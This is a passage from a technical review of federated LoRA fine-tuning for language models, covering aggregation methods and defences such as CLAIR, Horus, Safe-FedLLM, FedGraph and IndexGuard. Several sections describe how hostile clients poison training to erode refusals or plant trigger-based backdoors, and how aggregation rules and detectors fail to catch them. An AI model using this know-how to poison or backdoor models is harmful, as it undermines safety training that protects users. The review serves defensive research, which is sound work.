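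In *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) present RoLoRA, in which clients train B in one round and A in the next, keeping the other factor fixed. Clients send only the factor they just trained for the server to average, so every average is exact and each upload is half the usual size. For a simplified rank-1 linear model, the researchers proved that alternating reaches the correct factors exponentially fast, while freezing A can leave a permanent error. "Robust" in the title means robust to small adapters and larger numbers of clients, and the method has no defence against hostile clients.

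In the RoLoRA rounds that train A, the effective update is proportional to B·ΔA. After training, the columns of B may have very different lengths, so the same change can have a much larger effect in one row of A than in another. The server should therefore check updates with the inner-product formula instead of the plain norm of ΔA. The same applies in the rounds that train B once A has moved away from its random start.

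### Averaging the products exactly

Singhal and colleagues propose FedEx-LoRA, which lets clients train both factors in every round. The server averages the factors as usual, computes the averaging error and adds it to the frozen weights:

new W₀ = old W₀ + mean(B_i A_i) − B̄Ā.

Together with the averaged adapter, this gives exactly the average of the clients' products (apart from the α/r scale). In the test with Llama 3.2-3B, it scored 85.99%, close to the 86.37% for training on all the data in one place. The three clients held random samples of the data, so the test does not show how the method handles very uneven splits.

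The correction does not fit into the adapter because its rank can reach the number of clients times r. With ten clients at rank 16, the server may have to send a correction ten times as large as the adapter. It can reduce this size by sending only the strongest components, which introduces a small error. Clients that miss rounds must also receive the corrections from those rounds. If a client takes part in one round in eight, eight full corrections for an 84-megabyte adapter could total 6.7 gigabytes.

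An exact average is still a plain mean, which a single hostile client can move anywhere. FedEx-LoRA also makes the damage harder to undo because it adds part of each update to the normally frozen weights, so deleting the adapter no longer restores the original model. To restore it, an operator needs a copy of the original weights or a record of every change made to them.

GLoRA, the method that Chen, Liu and Zhu propose, gives the server a representation that does not depend on R:

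1. The server finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of each client's B. Replacing B by BR leaves this space unchanged.
2. It averages the projections onto the clients' spaces and takes the q directions that these spaces share most strongly.
3. It expresses every client's product in these q directions and averages the resulting coordinates.

The result is the average product, projected onto the shared directions. It is exact if q is at least the dimension of all the clients' spaces combined, so ten clients at rank 16 need at most q = 160. With a smaller q, the server loses directions that only a few clients use, whether those clients are honest or hostile. It must also reduce the result to each client's rank before sending it out, which can lose more information.

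The table compares the traffic for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, with ten clients in the round.

| Method | Values uploaded per client | Values downloaded per client | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging both factors | 131,072 | 131,072 | none of these |
| Frozen A | 65,536 | 65,536 | averaging error, privacy noise |
| RoLoRA | 65,536 | 65,536 | averaging error, limited flexibility |
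| FedEx-LoRA | 131,072 | up to 1,441,792 | averaging error |
| GLoRA | 131,072 | 131,072 | dependence on R, unequal ranks |

None of these methods detects hostile clients or limits their influence. A server could combine them with a robust rule, although such combinations remain untested. If q is large enough, distances between clients' GLoRA coordinates equal the distances between their products, so the server could run Krum directly on the coordinates. It could also take the median of the coordinates and still obtain a matrix of rank at most q, but the result would depend on the chosen directions.

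### CLAIR: looking outside a shared subspace

*Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) proposes CLAIR, which uses the adapter's structure to find contaminated clients, whether hostile or just unrelated to the others. It assumes that the rows of every benign client's A span nearly the same space, while B may differ freely, so benign clients read similar features from the input but use them differently. Contaminated clients' updates extend outside this space.

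The server proceeds in four steps:

1. It subtracts the clients' adapted weight matrices in pairs. The frozen weights cancel, so the server does not need to know them. For two benign clients, the difference is about (B_i − B_j)A.
2. It stacks all the differences and splits them into a low-rank part, which represents the shared structure, and a part that is nonzero for only some pairs.
3. It takes the shared space from the low-rank part and measures how much of each difference lies outside it.
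4. It keeps a client if this remainder is small in a sufficient share of its pairs, at least half.

Suppose four clients send one-row matrices that become (1, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3) once the frozen weights are subtracted. The first three differ from one another only in the horizontal direction, so each agrees with two of the other three clients. The fourth differs from every other client by 3 in the vertical direction and agrees with none. Distance alone would separate the clients less clearly, because the first and third are 3 apart, as are the second and fourth.

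CLAIR then produces a separate model for each client it keeps. If P projects onto the shared space, W_i is the client's own matrix and W̄ is the average over all the clients kept, the new matrix is

W_i P + W̄(I − P).

In CLAIR, each client keeps its own weights inside the shared space and takes the average outside it, where benign clients should differ only by noise. CLAIR cannot detect a harmful update that lies entirely inside the shared space, because the update looks like ordinary variation in B. However, CLAIR does not copy that update into other clients' models. This protection requires giving up a single global model, so CLAIR is not a direct replacement for FedAvg.

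The guarantees need more than an honest majority. The theorem on recovering the shared space requires

μ · r · φ < 1/16,

where φ is the share of client pairs that include a contaminated client, and μ, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the shared signal is spread over the pairs. One contaminated client among K gives φ = 2/K. The condition then requires more than 96 clients at rank 3 and more than 512 at rank 16. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the method can work without them.

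He and colleagues tested CLAIR well outside this range. In simulations with linear models and 40% contaminated clients, it classified at least 98% of clients correctly for 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 matrices. For 50 × 50 matrices, it found only 75% to 80% of the contaminated clients. They also trained a small Transformer to copy repeated sequences of letters, with nine benign clients and one trained on a mismatched task. The table gives the benign clients' average accuracy.

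| Method | Benign clients share one task | Benign clients' tasks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Local training only | 78.27% | 77.77% |
| FedAvg with all ten | 62.94% | 75.96% |
| FedAvg without the contaminated client | 79.17% | 76.96% |
| CLAIR | 78.48% | 77.90% |

CLAIR identified the contaminated client in both settings and avoided the large loss under FedAvg. But it improved on local training by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the benign clients gained very little from working together. The detection threshold also differed between the two settings (0.5 and 0.01), and an operator would not know in advance which one fits. The contaminated client did not try to evade detection.

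Computation could also limit CLAIR. Ten clients form 45 pairs, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix the stacked differences have 184,320 rows and 4,096 columns. The solver decomposes a matrix of that size at every step.

### Horus: using A as the signal

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, designed Horus specifically to defend against hostile clients. They found that A stayed more stable than B when clients' data differed or some clients attacked, so Horus uses only A to look for hostile clients.

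The server computes the singular values of each client's A, which measure its strength in different directions. It then calculates the share held by the five largest values and the entropy of all the values, which is higher when the strength is spread evenly. Clients whose figures differ strongly from the round's average get high scores, and the server discards clients that score above a set percentile. It averages the remaining clients' A and B separately, giving more weight to clients whose main direction agrees with that of the previous global adapter.

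The tests used ten clients, two of which attacked in each round from round 20. Across three image datasets, six attacks and three degrees of uneven data, Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 settings. Its average lead over the best competing defence was between 1.4 and 3.3 points. No client used a language model; some used convolutional networks and others recurrent ones, a mixture the competing defences were not designed for.

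In one experiment on CIFAR-10, detection with factor A alone led to an accuracy of 48.37%, compared with 37.60% for B alone and 39.77% for both. According to the researchers, B is sensitive to harmless differences, so using it causes the server to discard honest clients.

Several details limit what the filter can do:

- The suggested cut-off is the 95th percentile. With ten clients and different scores, the usual interpolation puts exactly one client above it, so the server would discard one client per round even though two are hostile. It would also discard one when nobody attacks.
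- The agreement weight ignores sign, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. A reversed matrix therefore gets the same weight as the original.
- The score does not depend on B at all, so a harmful change confined to B does not affect it.
- Replacing A by R⁻¹A can change its singular values without changing the model. The score therefore assumes that clients return the factors as training left them.

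A server could remove the dependence on R by scoring the singular values of the product BA, which it can also compute from small matrices. But the product includes B, whose instability made detection worse in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing the product, so it is unknown whether this score would still separate hostile clients from honest ones with unusual data.

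## Harmful training data that produces ordinary-looking updates

Even a server that measures every effective update exactly can miss a hostile client that trains normally on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, by Ye, Chai and colleagues, raised this problem and proposed repairing the model after aggregation. Later researchers trained classifiers to recognise the harmful updates.

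### Why size and direction look normal

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, each client ran ten steps of AdamW per round. AdamW divides each coordinate's gradient by its recent typical size, so one step moves a coordinate by roughly the learning rate at most. At their initial learning rate of 0.00005, ten steps move a coordinate by at most about 0.0005, whatever the client trains on. Training on harmful data therefore produces few updates large enough for a norm filter to reject or a clipping rule to shrink.

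The direction is also similar, because ordinary instruction data and harmful data both train the model to answer directly and in detail, though harmful data does so for requests the model should refuse. Ye and colleagues compared the updates of ten clients after 100 rounds, six trained on ordinary conversations and four on harmful data. The updates formed no clusters by cosine similarity, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

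In the main tests, three of ten clients trained Llama2-7B on the unsafe part of BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The other seven used LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The attack reduced the model's safety score from 82.9% to 49.8%. When each of six robust aggregation rules replaced the plain mean, the score was between 46.0% and 56.0%.

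### What the safety score measures

This score, called Rule, uses AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. In the standard procedure, a program searches each reply for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts the reply as safe if it finds one. The score is the percentage of safe replies. String matching takes little compute, but it counts a reply as safe if it apologises and then complies, and counts a harmless reply as unsafe if it lacks the expected words.

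MD-Judge, a language model trained to classify replies as safe or unsafe, is usually stricter than the Rule string match. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on WildChat, another set of real conversations, with no hostile clients. The model scored 84.8% on Rule but only 53.9% on MD-Judge, so at least 30.9% of its replies passed the string match even though MD-Judge rated them unsafe. A high Rule score is weaker evidence of safety than a judgement of the whole reply, because it shows only that the model still produces refusals.

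### How the older rules performed

Tao and colleagues tested robust aggregation rules and their own defence, Safe-FedLLM, with three hostile clients among ten. The table gives Rule scores for runs in which the hostile clients trained on BeaverTails. DnC, one of the older rules, removes updates that stand out along the main direction in which the clients' updates differ. FLAME combines clustering, clipping and noise. The last three rows show versions of Safe-FedLLM.

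| Method | Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no hostile clients | 90.77 | 84.81 | 97.69 | 97.31 |
| FedAvg | 51.73 | 49.42 | 60.77 | 61.35 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.19 | 45.96 | 72.88 | 72.88 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.54 | 47.51 | 60.38 | 65.77 |
| FLAME | 52.50 | 43.46 | 77.88 | 75.00 |
| LASA | 61.73 | 45.58 | 67.50 | 68.46 |
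| DnC | 60.00 | 48.65 | 80.58 | 76.54 |
| Step variant | 88.85 | 80.58 | 70.38 | 83.65 |
| Client variant | 84.42 | 82.12 | 69.04 | 83.85 |
| Shadow variant | 91.92 | 79.42 | 97.88 | 97.50 |

In the first column, LASA, the best of the older rules, recovered about a quarter of the lost score. The shadow variant recovered all of it, and its 1.2-point lead over training without hostile clients is within sampling error. The MD-Judge results were similar, with 14.8% for FedAvg, 20.6% for Multi-Krum and 77.1% for the shadow variant.

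The paper's conclusion that traditional statistical defences fail fits Llama better than Qwen. On Qwen with LMSYS-Chat, DnC recovered more than half of the loss. DnC, FLAME, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold all scored higher there than the step and client variants on both MD-Judge and Rule. These results appear only in the appendix.

### Three clients per round

The server in these experiments sampled only three of the ten clients in each round. With three hostile clients in the population, the number in a round follows from counting the 120 possible samples:

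- 35 samples (29%) contain no hostile client.
- 63 samples (53%) contain one.
- 22 samples (18%) contain two or three, so the hostile clients form a majority.

With three clients, Krum's original condition allows no hostile ones, so 71% of the 100 rounds fell outside its guarantee. The version that counts one more neighbour allows one hostile client, which still leaves about 18% of rounds outside the guarantee. Even with one hostile client among three, the minimum error for any rule is as large as the full spread of the honest updates. Ye and colleagues used the same sampling in their main tests, so neither comparison shows how these rules perform with enough clients.

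An earlier test by Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), reported in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, did not have this problem. All 15 clients took part in every round and three were hostile, so honest clients always outnumbered hostile ones 12 to 3. The researchers trained Phi-3.5-Mini for 20 rounds and measured how often it complied with harmful AdvBench requests. Before training, the model complied with 1.3% of them.

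| Rule | All honest clients train on medicine | All honest clients train on mathematics | Six on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

The median failed even though every round had the honest majority it requires, so small samples cannot fully explain the failure. Its guarantee keeps each coordinate within the range of the honest updates, but harmful training can apparently succeed within that range. The same holds for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

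ClippedClustering, which clips the updates and then groups them by direction, stopped the attack almost completely when the honest clients all trained on one subject. Harmful updates can therefore be distinguished without labelled examples. But the rule failed when the honest clients were split between medicine and mathematics, probably because the largest difference among the updates was then between those two subjects. A rule that separates out one unusual group would then split the honest clients by subject instead of isolating the hostile ones. An operator whose clients include clinics and law firms is closer to this mixed case than to the single-subject one.

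### A classifier trained on labelled updates

Safe-FedLLM replaces the comparison between clients with a classifier, called a probe, that the operator trains in advance:

1. The operator simulates federated training with half the clients hostile, and records changes to the adapter's B factors in the model's first layer. The examples come from the first ten rounds.
2. It joins these changes into one vector and scales the vector to length 1, so that only direction counts.
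3. It fits a logistic regression, s = σ(a·x + c), where x is the vector, a and c are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability that the update is harmful.
4. During real training, the probe flags an update if s is at least 0.8.

The paper gives 3.41 million trainable parameters for Llama3.1-8B at rank 8. That count matches adapters on only the query and value matrices. If those are the adapted matrices, x has 40,960 coordinates, or 1.2% of the adapter.

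Such a small classifier can detect harmful updates that cosine similarity misses because it learns from the labels which direction separates them from honest ones. Suppose every harmful update has a component of 0.05 along one particular direction, honest updates have none on average, and everything else is random. Chance variation along that direction is about 1/√40,960 = 0.005, so the harmful updates stand out by ten standard deviations. But the shared component raises the cosine between two harmful updates by only 0.05² = 0.0025, which is less than the cosine's chance variation. A server that compares updates in pairs would therefore find no cluster, which is consistent with what Ye and colleagues found.

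The three variants turn the probe's output into a weight for each client:

- The step variant scores the change after each of ten local steps. The client's weight is the share of its steps that passed, with older rounds counting less.
- The client variant scores only the final update and averages the resulting weights over the rounds in which the client took part.
- In the shadow variant, the client trains a second adapter that never enters the global model, and the probe scores that adapter after each step. If the probe flags a share ρ of the steps, the weight is (1 − ρ)⁷.

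The exponent makes the shadow variant severe. One flagged step in ten cuts a client's weight to 0.48, and five cut it to 0.008. The client variant is much milder, leaving a weight of 0.13 even when the probe assigns a 100% probability that an update is harmful. In a round with two honest clients and one hostile client, all with datasets of equal size, the hostile client would supply about 6% of the average. That may be too much, since Li and colleagues found that LoRA models usually complied with more than 70% of harmful requests by round 20 in tests with one or five hostile clients among 15.

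The server divides the weights by their sum, so three hostile clients with equally tiny weights would regain full control of a round. To prevent this, it skips any round in which the average weight is below 0.2. The probe evaluates each client separately and does not require an honest majority. With half the clients hostile, the shadow variant still scored 94.0% on Rule in the first setting of the table.

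### What the classifier's results depend on

On Llama3.1-8B with 30% hostile clients, the shadow variant flagged every hostile step and no honest ones in all four dataset combinations. The client variant caught every hostile update and wrongly flagged 2.5% to 7.5% of honest ones. These percentages are consistent with 20 hostile and 40 honest uploads, the total three clients would produce in 20 rounds, so the near-perfect figures seem to cover only the first fifth of training.

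Honest updates change as the global model changes, so the precision of the step and client variants falls steadily in later rounds. Tao and colleagues therefore freeze these two variants' weights after round 20. Freezing assumes that a client's behaviour never changes, because a client with a good record at round 20 keeps its weight for the remaining 80 rounds. The shadow variant avoids freezing because its second adapter does not follow the global model, but in their measurements it doubles memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes.

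The shadow variant also relies on evidence that the client produces. The server cannot confirm that a client trained the second adapter on the same data as the first, and if the data differed, a clean score gives no information about the update that enters the model. The step variant has a similar weakness because the server cannot observe the intermediate steps. Only the client variant tests exactly what the server averages, and it scored lowest of the three in both LMSYS-Chat columns. The best results in the table therefore depend on hostile clients cooperating with the check.

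Three further requirements narrow the method's use:

- The operator needs labelled harmful updates. In the experiments, the probe's training examples came from the same four datasets as the clients' data, although Tao and colleagues excluded overlapping samples. Neither the main tests nor the appendices include harmful data from a new source or a client that tries to evade the probe.
- The clients must start from the same random A as the probe's training runs. B begins at zero and its first gradient is a product that includes A, so another random A produces different entries in B even on identical data.
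- A different base model needs its own probe. Tao and colleagues expect poor transfer even between versions of one architecture.

The probe is also poorly suited to sparse updates. It reads only the first layer, which overheated devices in Thermo-FL freeze first, so the server may receive nothing to score. If a client sends only part of that layer, filling the gaps with zeros would change the vector's direction, and the probe uses only the direction. Nobody has tested the probe on sparse updates.

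### When the kind of harm changes

In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) retested all three variants on four tasks in sequence, each with a different kind of harm: physical safety, privacy, deception, then digital security. They again used Llama3.1-8B and ten clients, three of them hostile, with three clients taking part in each round and 100 rounds for each task. The table gives the average Rule score over the tasks learned so far.

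| Method | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46.6 | 59.7 | 45.5 | 53.8 |
| Step variant | 84.4 | 90.0 | 56.2 | 90.8 |
| Client variant | 62.5 | 72.0 | 50.3 | 74.5 |
| Shadow variant | 53.4 | 90.6 | 80.5 | 92.1 |
| Safe-FCL | 90.4 | 93.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |

The shadow variant, nearly perfect in its original tests, was only 7 points better than FedAvg after the first task. The step variant lost 34 points on the third task, which is consistent with Ma and colleagues' argument that fixed detectors may miss new threats. But FedAvg, which has no detector, lost 14 points on the same task, so part of the drop comes from the task itself. The strong recovery on the fourth task also shows that the result of a single evaluation depends heavily on when it is run.

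Safe-FCL retrains its detector for each task and blocks changes along the directions that mattered most for detecting earlier harms, so that the detector doesn't forget them. It then compares the size and direction of each module's effective update with past updates, rather than comparing the LoRA factors, because different factors can give the same product. Safe-FCL's final lead over the shadow variant is 0.4 points, well within sampling error, but its 5-point lead after the third task is larger than sampling error alone would explain.

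The two checks in Safe-FCL are less independent than they seem. A module's weight is multiplied by

exp[−λ(1 − s)D],

where s is the client's safety score from the detector, D is the module's deviation from past behaviour, and λ is a constant. If s is 1, the factor is 1 however large D becomes. The detector gets its evidence from a separate local training run, much as the shadow variant does, so a misleading run would switch off the second check too. The method also still needs labelled harmful updates, now for every new task.

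### Detectors without labelled attacks

Some detectors work without labelled attacks, though no one has yet shown that any of them can replace the probe here. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) looks only at changes to a model's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. The server compares each client with a record of past clients, and if the current clients form two groups, it keeps the group that deviates less. With 40% of 200 clients hostile, models trained with FedLNS predicted test text better than models trained with six competing defences. However, the hostile clients trained on wrong words, which damages ordinary predictions, whereas harmful instructions use fluent text. The experiments also trained whole models from scratch, while a standard LoRA client leaves the normalisation layers frozen. The experiments also excluded clients that imitate honest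 changes.

*FedGraph* (2026) builds a graph of the similarities among clients' updates and looks for outliers. It was tested on Llama against attacks that combined hidden triggers with harmful compliance. On requests without the trigger, the attacks succeeded 40% to 47% of the time under FedAvg, 39% to 50% under FLAME, and at most 1% under FedGraph. These results add to the evidence that comparing clients' updates can sometimes detect harmful training.

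A detector might also learn from harmless substitutes. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) addresses adapters that make image models generate child sexual abuse material. A safety team cannot use these adapters as training examples, so it trains harmless ones that differ in a permitted attribute, such as the subject's age, and the detector learns to recognise that attribute from their weights. It remains untested whether a similar substitute exists for a language model's willingness to comply with harmful requests.

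### Repairing the model after aggregation

In the defence by Ye and colleagues, the server does not try to identify hostile clients but fine-tunes the combined adapter after the last round, for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some pair harmful requests with safe replies, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The researchers compared three sources for these examples, using the attack on Llama2-7B with BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat.

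| Model | Rule | MD-Judge | Helpfulness (MT-Bench, first turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 82.9% | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| FedAvg, attacked | 49.8% | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| Repaired with existing data | 68.7% | 44.2% | 4.11 |
| Repaired with another model's data | 77.3% | 84.2% | 4.23 |
| Repaired with the model's own data | 62.7% | 72.9% | 3.73 |

Repair with examples from another model worked best and did not reduce helpfulness. The aggregation rule hardly mattered after this repair. Scores ranged from 77.3% with FedAvg to 81.4% with the highest-scoring of six robust rules. Since the server needs only the finished model, the method should work equally well when clients send sparse updates.

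The repair can reduce accuracy on the task the clients wanted to learn. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach in which three hostile clients took part only in the first rounds. The models' compliance with harmful requests rose to as much as 57% on AdvBench and did not fall noticeably during later honest training. A few rounds of safety training brought it below 10%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the safety training reduced accuracy by up to 3% on medical questions (the target task) and by 20% on mathematics.

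Repairing the model only after the last round also leaves the earlier models unprotected, and every participating client receives one of them. An operator can add safety training between rounds, but each addition may reduce accuracy again. *FedDetox* (2026) instead filters toxic examples on the client's device before training. Toxic text can cause the same damage without an attacker, so the filter is useful for honest clients that do not know their data contains it, but a hostile client can skip the filter.

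## Backdoors and comparing clients with one another

An operator can repair a model's refusals because the operator knows which requests the model should refuse, but the operator does not know which inputs trigger a backdoor. To plant one, a hostile client trains on ordinary examples with correct answers and on examples that pair a trigger with the attacker's chosen answer. It minimises the loss on the ordinary examples plus a multiple of the loss on the triggered ones, and an adapter can make both losses small.

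Accuracy tests miss backdoors because they contain almost no triggers. The AG News dataset, for instance, has 7,600 test articles. If a trigger phrase occurred in one article in 10,000, the test set would contain fewer than one on average, and a backdoor that always worked would change the score by about 0.01 percentage points. Searching for the trigger is also difficult, because researchers have used rare words, fixed sentences, grammatical patterns and a biblical writing style, and an operator cannot try every possibility.

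### How a shared trigger spreads

*INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) measured how quickly federated adapters learn a backdoor. Three of the ten clients were hostile and put a trigger into 10% of their examples. When all three used the same sentence as the trigger, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's answer) rose from 0.167 in round 1 to 0.829 in round 5 and nearly 0.99 in round 9. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed near 0.91 throughout.

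Smaller attacks also worked. With two hostile clients among ten, each poisoning 5% of its data, the success rate approached 1 within 30 rounds on both the small model BERT-base and Llama-2-7B. If all the clients held equal amounts of data, only 1% of the training examples contained the trigger.

The backdoor spread more slowly when the three hostile clients each used a different trigger. The average success rate reached only 0.334 by round 10, and Dogani and colleagues conclude that a shared trigger favours the attacker. However, the comparison also changed the number of clients using each trigger, from three to one. An attacker also needs only one trigger that works well, and an average can hide it.

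### Two opposite conclusions from similarity

Hostile clients that train towards the same hidden behaviour may send similar updates, and existing defences treat similarity in opposite ways. Krum and FLAME both favour updates in the main cluster. Krum favours an update with many close neighbours. FLAME groups clients by the direction of their updates and removes those that deviate from the main group. It then clips the remaining updates to the median norm and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that remains.

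FoolsGold compares the clients' past updates and reduces the weight of clients whose updates keep pointing in similar directions. Clients controlled by one attacker share a goal, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients, which hold different data.

An example with a single coordinate shows how each inference can fail. In one round, five honest clients send 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and two hostile clients both send 3. Krum with f = 2 scores each client by summing its three smallest squared distances to other clients. Each hostile client scores 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, the lowest score, so Krum outputs 3. In another round, two honest clients with similar data both send 11, and the only hostile client sends −4. A rule that removes the closest pair discards those two honest clients and keeps the hostile one.

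| | Two hostile clients agree | Two honest clients agree |
|---|---|---|
| Honest values | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 2, 5, 8, 11, 11 |
| Hostile values | 3, 3 | −4 |
| Mean of honest values | 8 | 7.4 |
| Plain mean of all values | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Krum | 3 | 8 |
| Remove the closest pair, then average | 8 | 2.75 |

In each round, the rule that fails does worse than a plain mean. Both rounds meet Krum's condition on the number of clients, so the failure comes from the wide spread of the honest values.

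*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* reports similar failures in experiments with five honest and two hostile clients. Multi-Krum sometimes gave hostile clients a weight of about 0.20, the same as the honest clients it selected. FoolsGold suppressed both hostile clients but also excluded one honest client in most rounds.

### FedGraph: describing each client's place in the group

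*FedGraph* starts from the observation that hostile clients agree unusually closely. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and links two clients if the value exceeds 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links the client has, how often the shortest path between two other clients runs through it, and how close it is to all the others.
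3. It clusters the clients by these three numbers. The main cluster must contain more than half the clients, and the server gives zero weight to any client it classifies as an outlier.

The second step lets honest clients form a cluster even when their updates have little in common. In one published round, four of the ten clients were hostile. Each hostile client linked to the other three, while the six honest clients had no links. The honest clients therefore had identical descriptions and became the main cluster. FLAME looks for a cluster among the updates themselves, where these honest clients would have been scattered.

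In another published round, the honest clients were also all linked to one another, with five links each, so close agreement no longer distinguished the hostile group. FedGraph could separate the two groups only because they differed in size, which gave them different descriptions. The final decision therefore still depends on an honest majority.

The researchers tested five kinds of trigger on Llama-2-7B with four hostile clients among ten, all of which took part in every round. The hostile clients taught the model to give insulting answers.

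| Method | Hostile updates removed | Honest updates removed |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 8% to 31% | 40% to 61% |
| FedGraph | 92.5% to 100% | 0% to 5% |

On average, FedGraph removed 95.5% of hostile updates and 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME did worse than removing clients at random, which would happen if it misclassified the tight hostile group as the honest majority. The hostile clients poisoned half their data, ten times the share in IndexGuard's main tests, which probably made their updates easier to link.

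Detection weakened when the clients' data was very uneven. The average true positive rate fell to 85%, and for a trigger that mentions the current year it fell to 56%, with 15% of honest updates removed. But the attack success rate in these runs never exceeded 1%, so missing some hostile updates does not always leave a working backdoor.

According to the abstract, attack success is consistently below 10%, but the paper's own results contradict this. The trigger that mentions the current year still made Llama comply with harmful requests 21% of the time and refuse ordinary requests 15% of the time. Another trigger made it refuse ordinary requests 18% of the time. In sentiment classification, attack success was 29% to 50% across three models. The backdoor did not cause most of this, since the same models gave the attacker's answer almost as often without the trigger.

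FedGraph's effect on ordinary performance is harder to judge. The paper reports a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and more than 255,000 with FedAvg, where lower perplexity means better text prediction. A model that guessed uniformly among all possible tokens would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is at most about 152,000 for the models tested. The FedAvg result is worse than that, which suggests a fault in the training or the measurement, so the comparison is weak evidence that FedGraph preserves usefulness.

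### Comparing groups instead of pairs

The hypergraph method extends the comparison from pairs of clients to larger groups. Its threat model lets hostile clients send any parameters within a limit on the size of their effective updates:

Σ ‖U_ℓ‖² ≤ ε²,

where U_ℓ is a client's effective update in layer ℓ and the sum runs over all adapted layers. A filter that allows effective updates of norm ε would catch none of them. Hostile clients also see each global model, but not the honest clients' data.

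For each client, the server forms a group of that client and its nearest neighbours. A neural network combines the members' updates into a summary of each group and passes the summaries back to the members. It then uses the result to predict which clients belong together. A client gets less weight if the network predicts its links to other clients badly or if the network's representation of it has changed sharply since the previous round. The network needs no labelled attacks.

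Over 50 rounds on AG News, the weights of both hostile clients fell to about zero and stayed there, while all five honest clients kept positive weights. Across two models and two datasets, the method's accuracy was only 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than the best of Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust. Removing the exchange between clients and groups lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* reports accuracy, perplexity and prediction confidence, but no backdoor success rate. A backdoor could leave all three measures unchanged, so the results are evidence of robustness only against attacks that degrade ordinary performance.

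The design compares effective updates, which avoids the problem that different factors can give the same product. But the server then averages the raw factors, which brings back the averaging error. The description of the experiments gives the flattened low-rank update as the defence's input, so the tests may have compared factors instead of effective updates.

### Why secure aggregation blocks these checks

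FedGraph and the hypergraph method need access to every client's update, as do norm filters, directional checks, Krum and the classifier in Safe-FedLLM. This weakens the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide, because an update can show whether a particular record was in the training data, or even reveal parts of its text.

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, and one adds it to its value while the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose three clients hold 2, 5 and −1. Clients 1 and 2 share the number 40, clients 1 and 3 share 17, and clients 2 and 3 share 30.

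- Client 1 sends 2 + 40 + 17 = 59.
- Client 2 sends 5 − 40 + 30 = −5.
- Client 3 sends −1 − 17 − 30 = −48.

The random numbers cancel in the sum, leaving 2 + 5 − 1 = 6. Real protocols draw them from such a large range that the server can learn nothing about a client's value from a single message. The server therefore cannot compute the norm of a client's update, its distance from another client's update, or a median. If client 3 held −100 instead of −1, the server would receive a different sum but could not tell which client caused the change.

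Two servers that hold secret shares of the updates, as in ABBR, can get around this as long as they do not pool their shares, but the computation is slow. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ABBR, report that running FLAME on secret shares took 14,840 seconds, or more than four hours, for one round with 32 clients and an image model of about 11 million parameters. Most of that time goes to computing the distances between pairs of clients, which takes longer as the updates get longer. An adapter with 41.9 million parameters might therefore take about 15 hours per round.

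ABBR's random projection reduces the growth in secure multiplications from n²d to n² log n, where n is the number of clients and d is the length of an update. This reduction applies to rules that compare whole updates. The median and the trimmed mean need secure comparisons on every coordinate, which take more work than multiplications.

### IndexGuard: comparing positions without values

IndexGuard needs only one server. Each client reveals where its largest changes are, but not their values or signs, and the server uses these positions to decide whose updates to combine. A round works as follows:

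1. Each client trains its adapter and finds the K coordinates that changed most in the factors for the query and value matrices.
2. It sends the server the indices of these coordinates.
3. For each pair of clients, the server divides the number of shared indices by K to get their overlap.
4. It clusters the clients by overlap and computes each cluster's cohesion, the average overlap between its members.
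5. It treats the largest cluster as honest. It removes another cluster if its cohesion is at least 0.05 above the median for all clusters and it has at most 0.7 times as many members as the largest.
6. The remaining clients send their full updates through secure aggregation.

Suppose K = 4, and three clients report {3, 8, 15, 20}, {3, 8, 15, 41} and {5, 8, 22, 37}. The first two have an overlap of 0.75, and each has an overlap of 0.25 with the third. The size limit in step 5 protects large groups of honest clients with similar data. But with two clusters, it also prevents the server from removing a hostile group of more than 41% of the clients.

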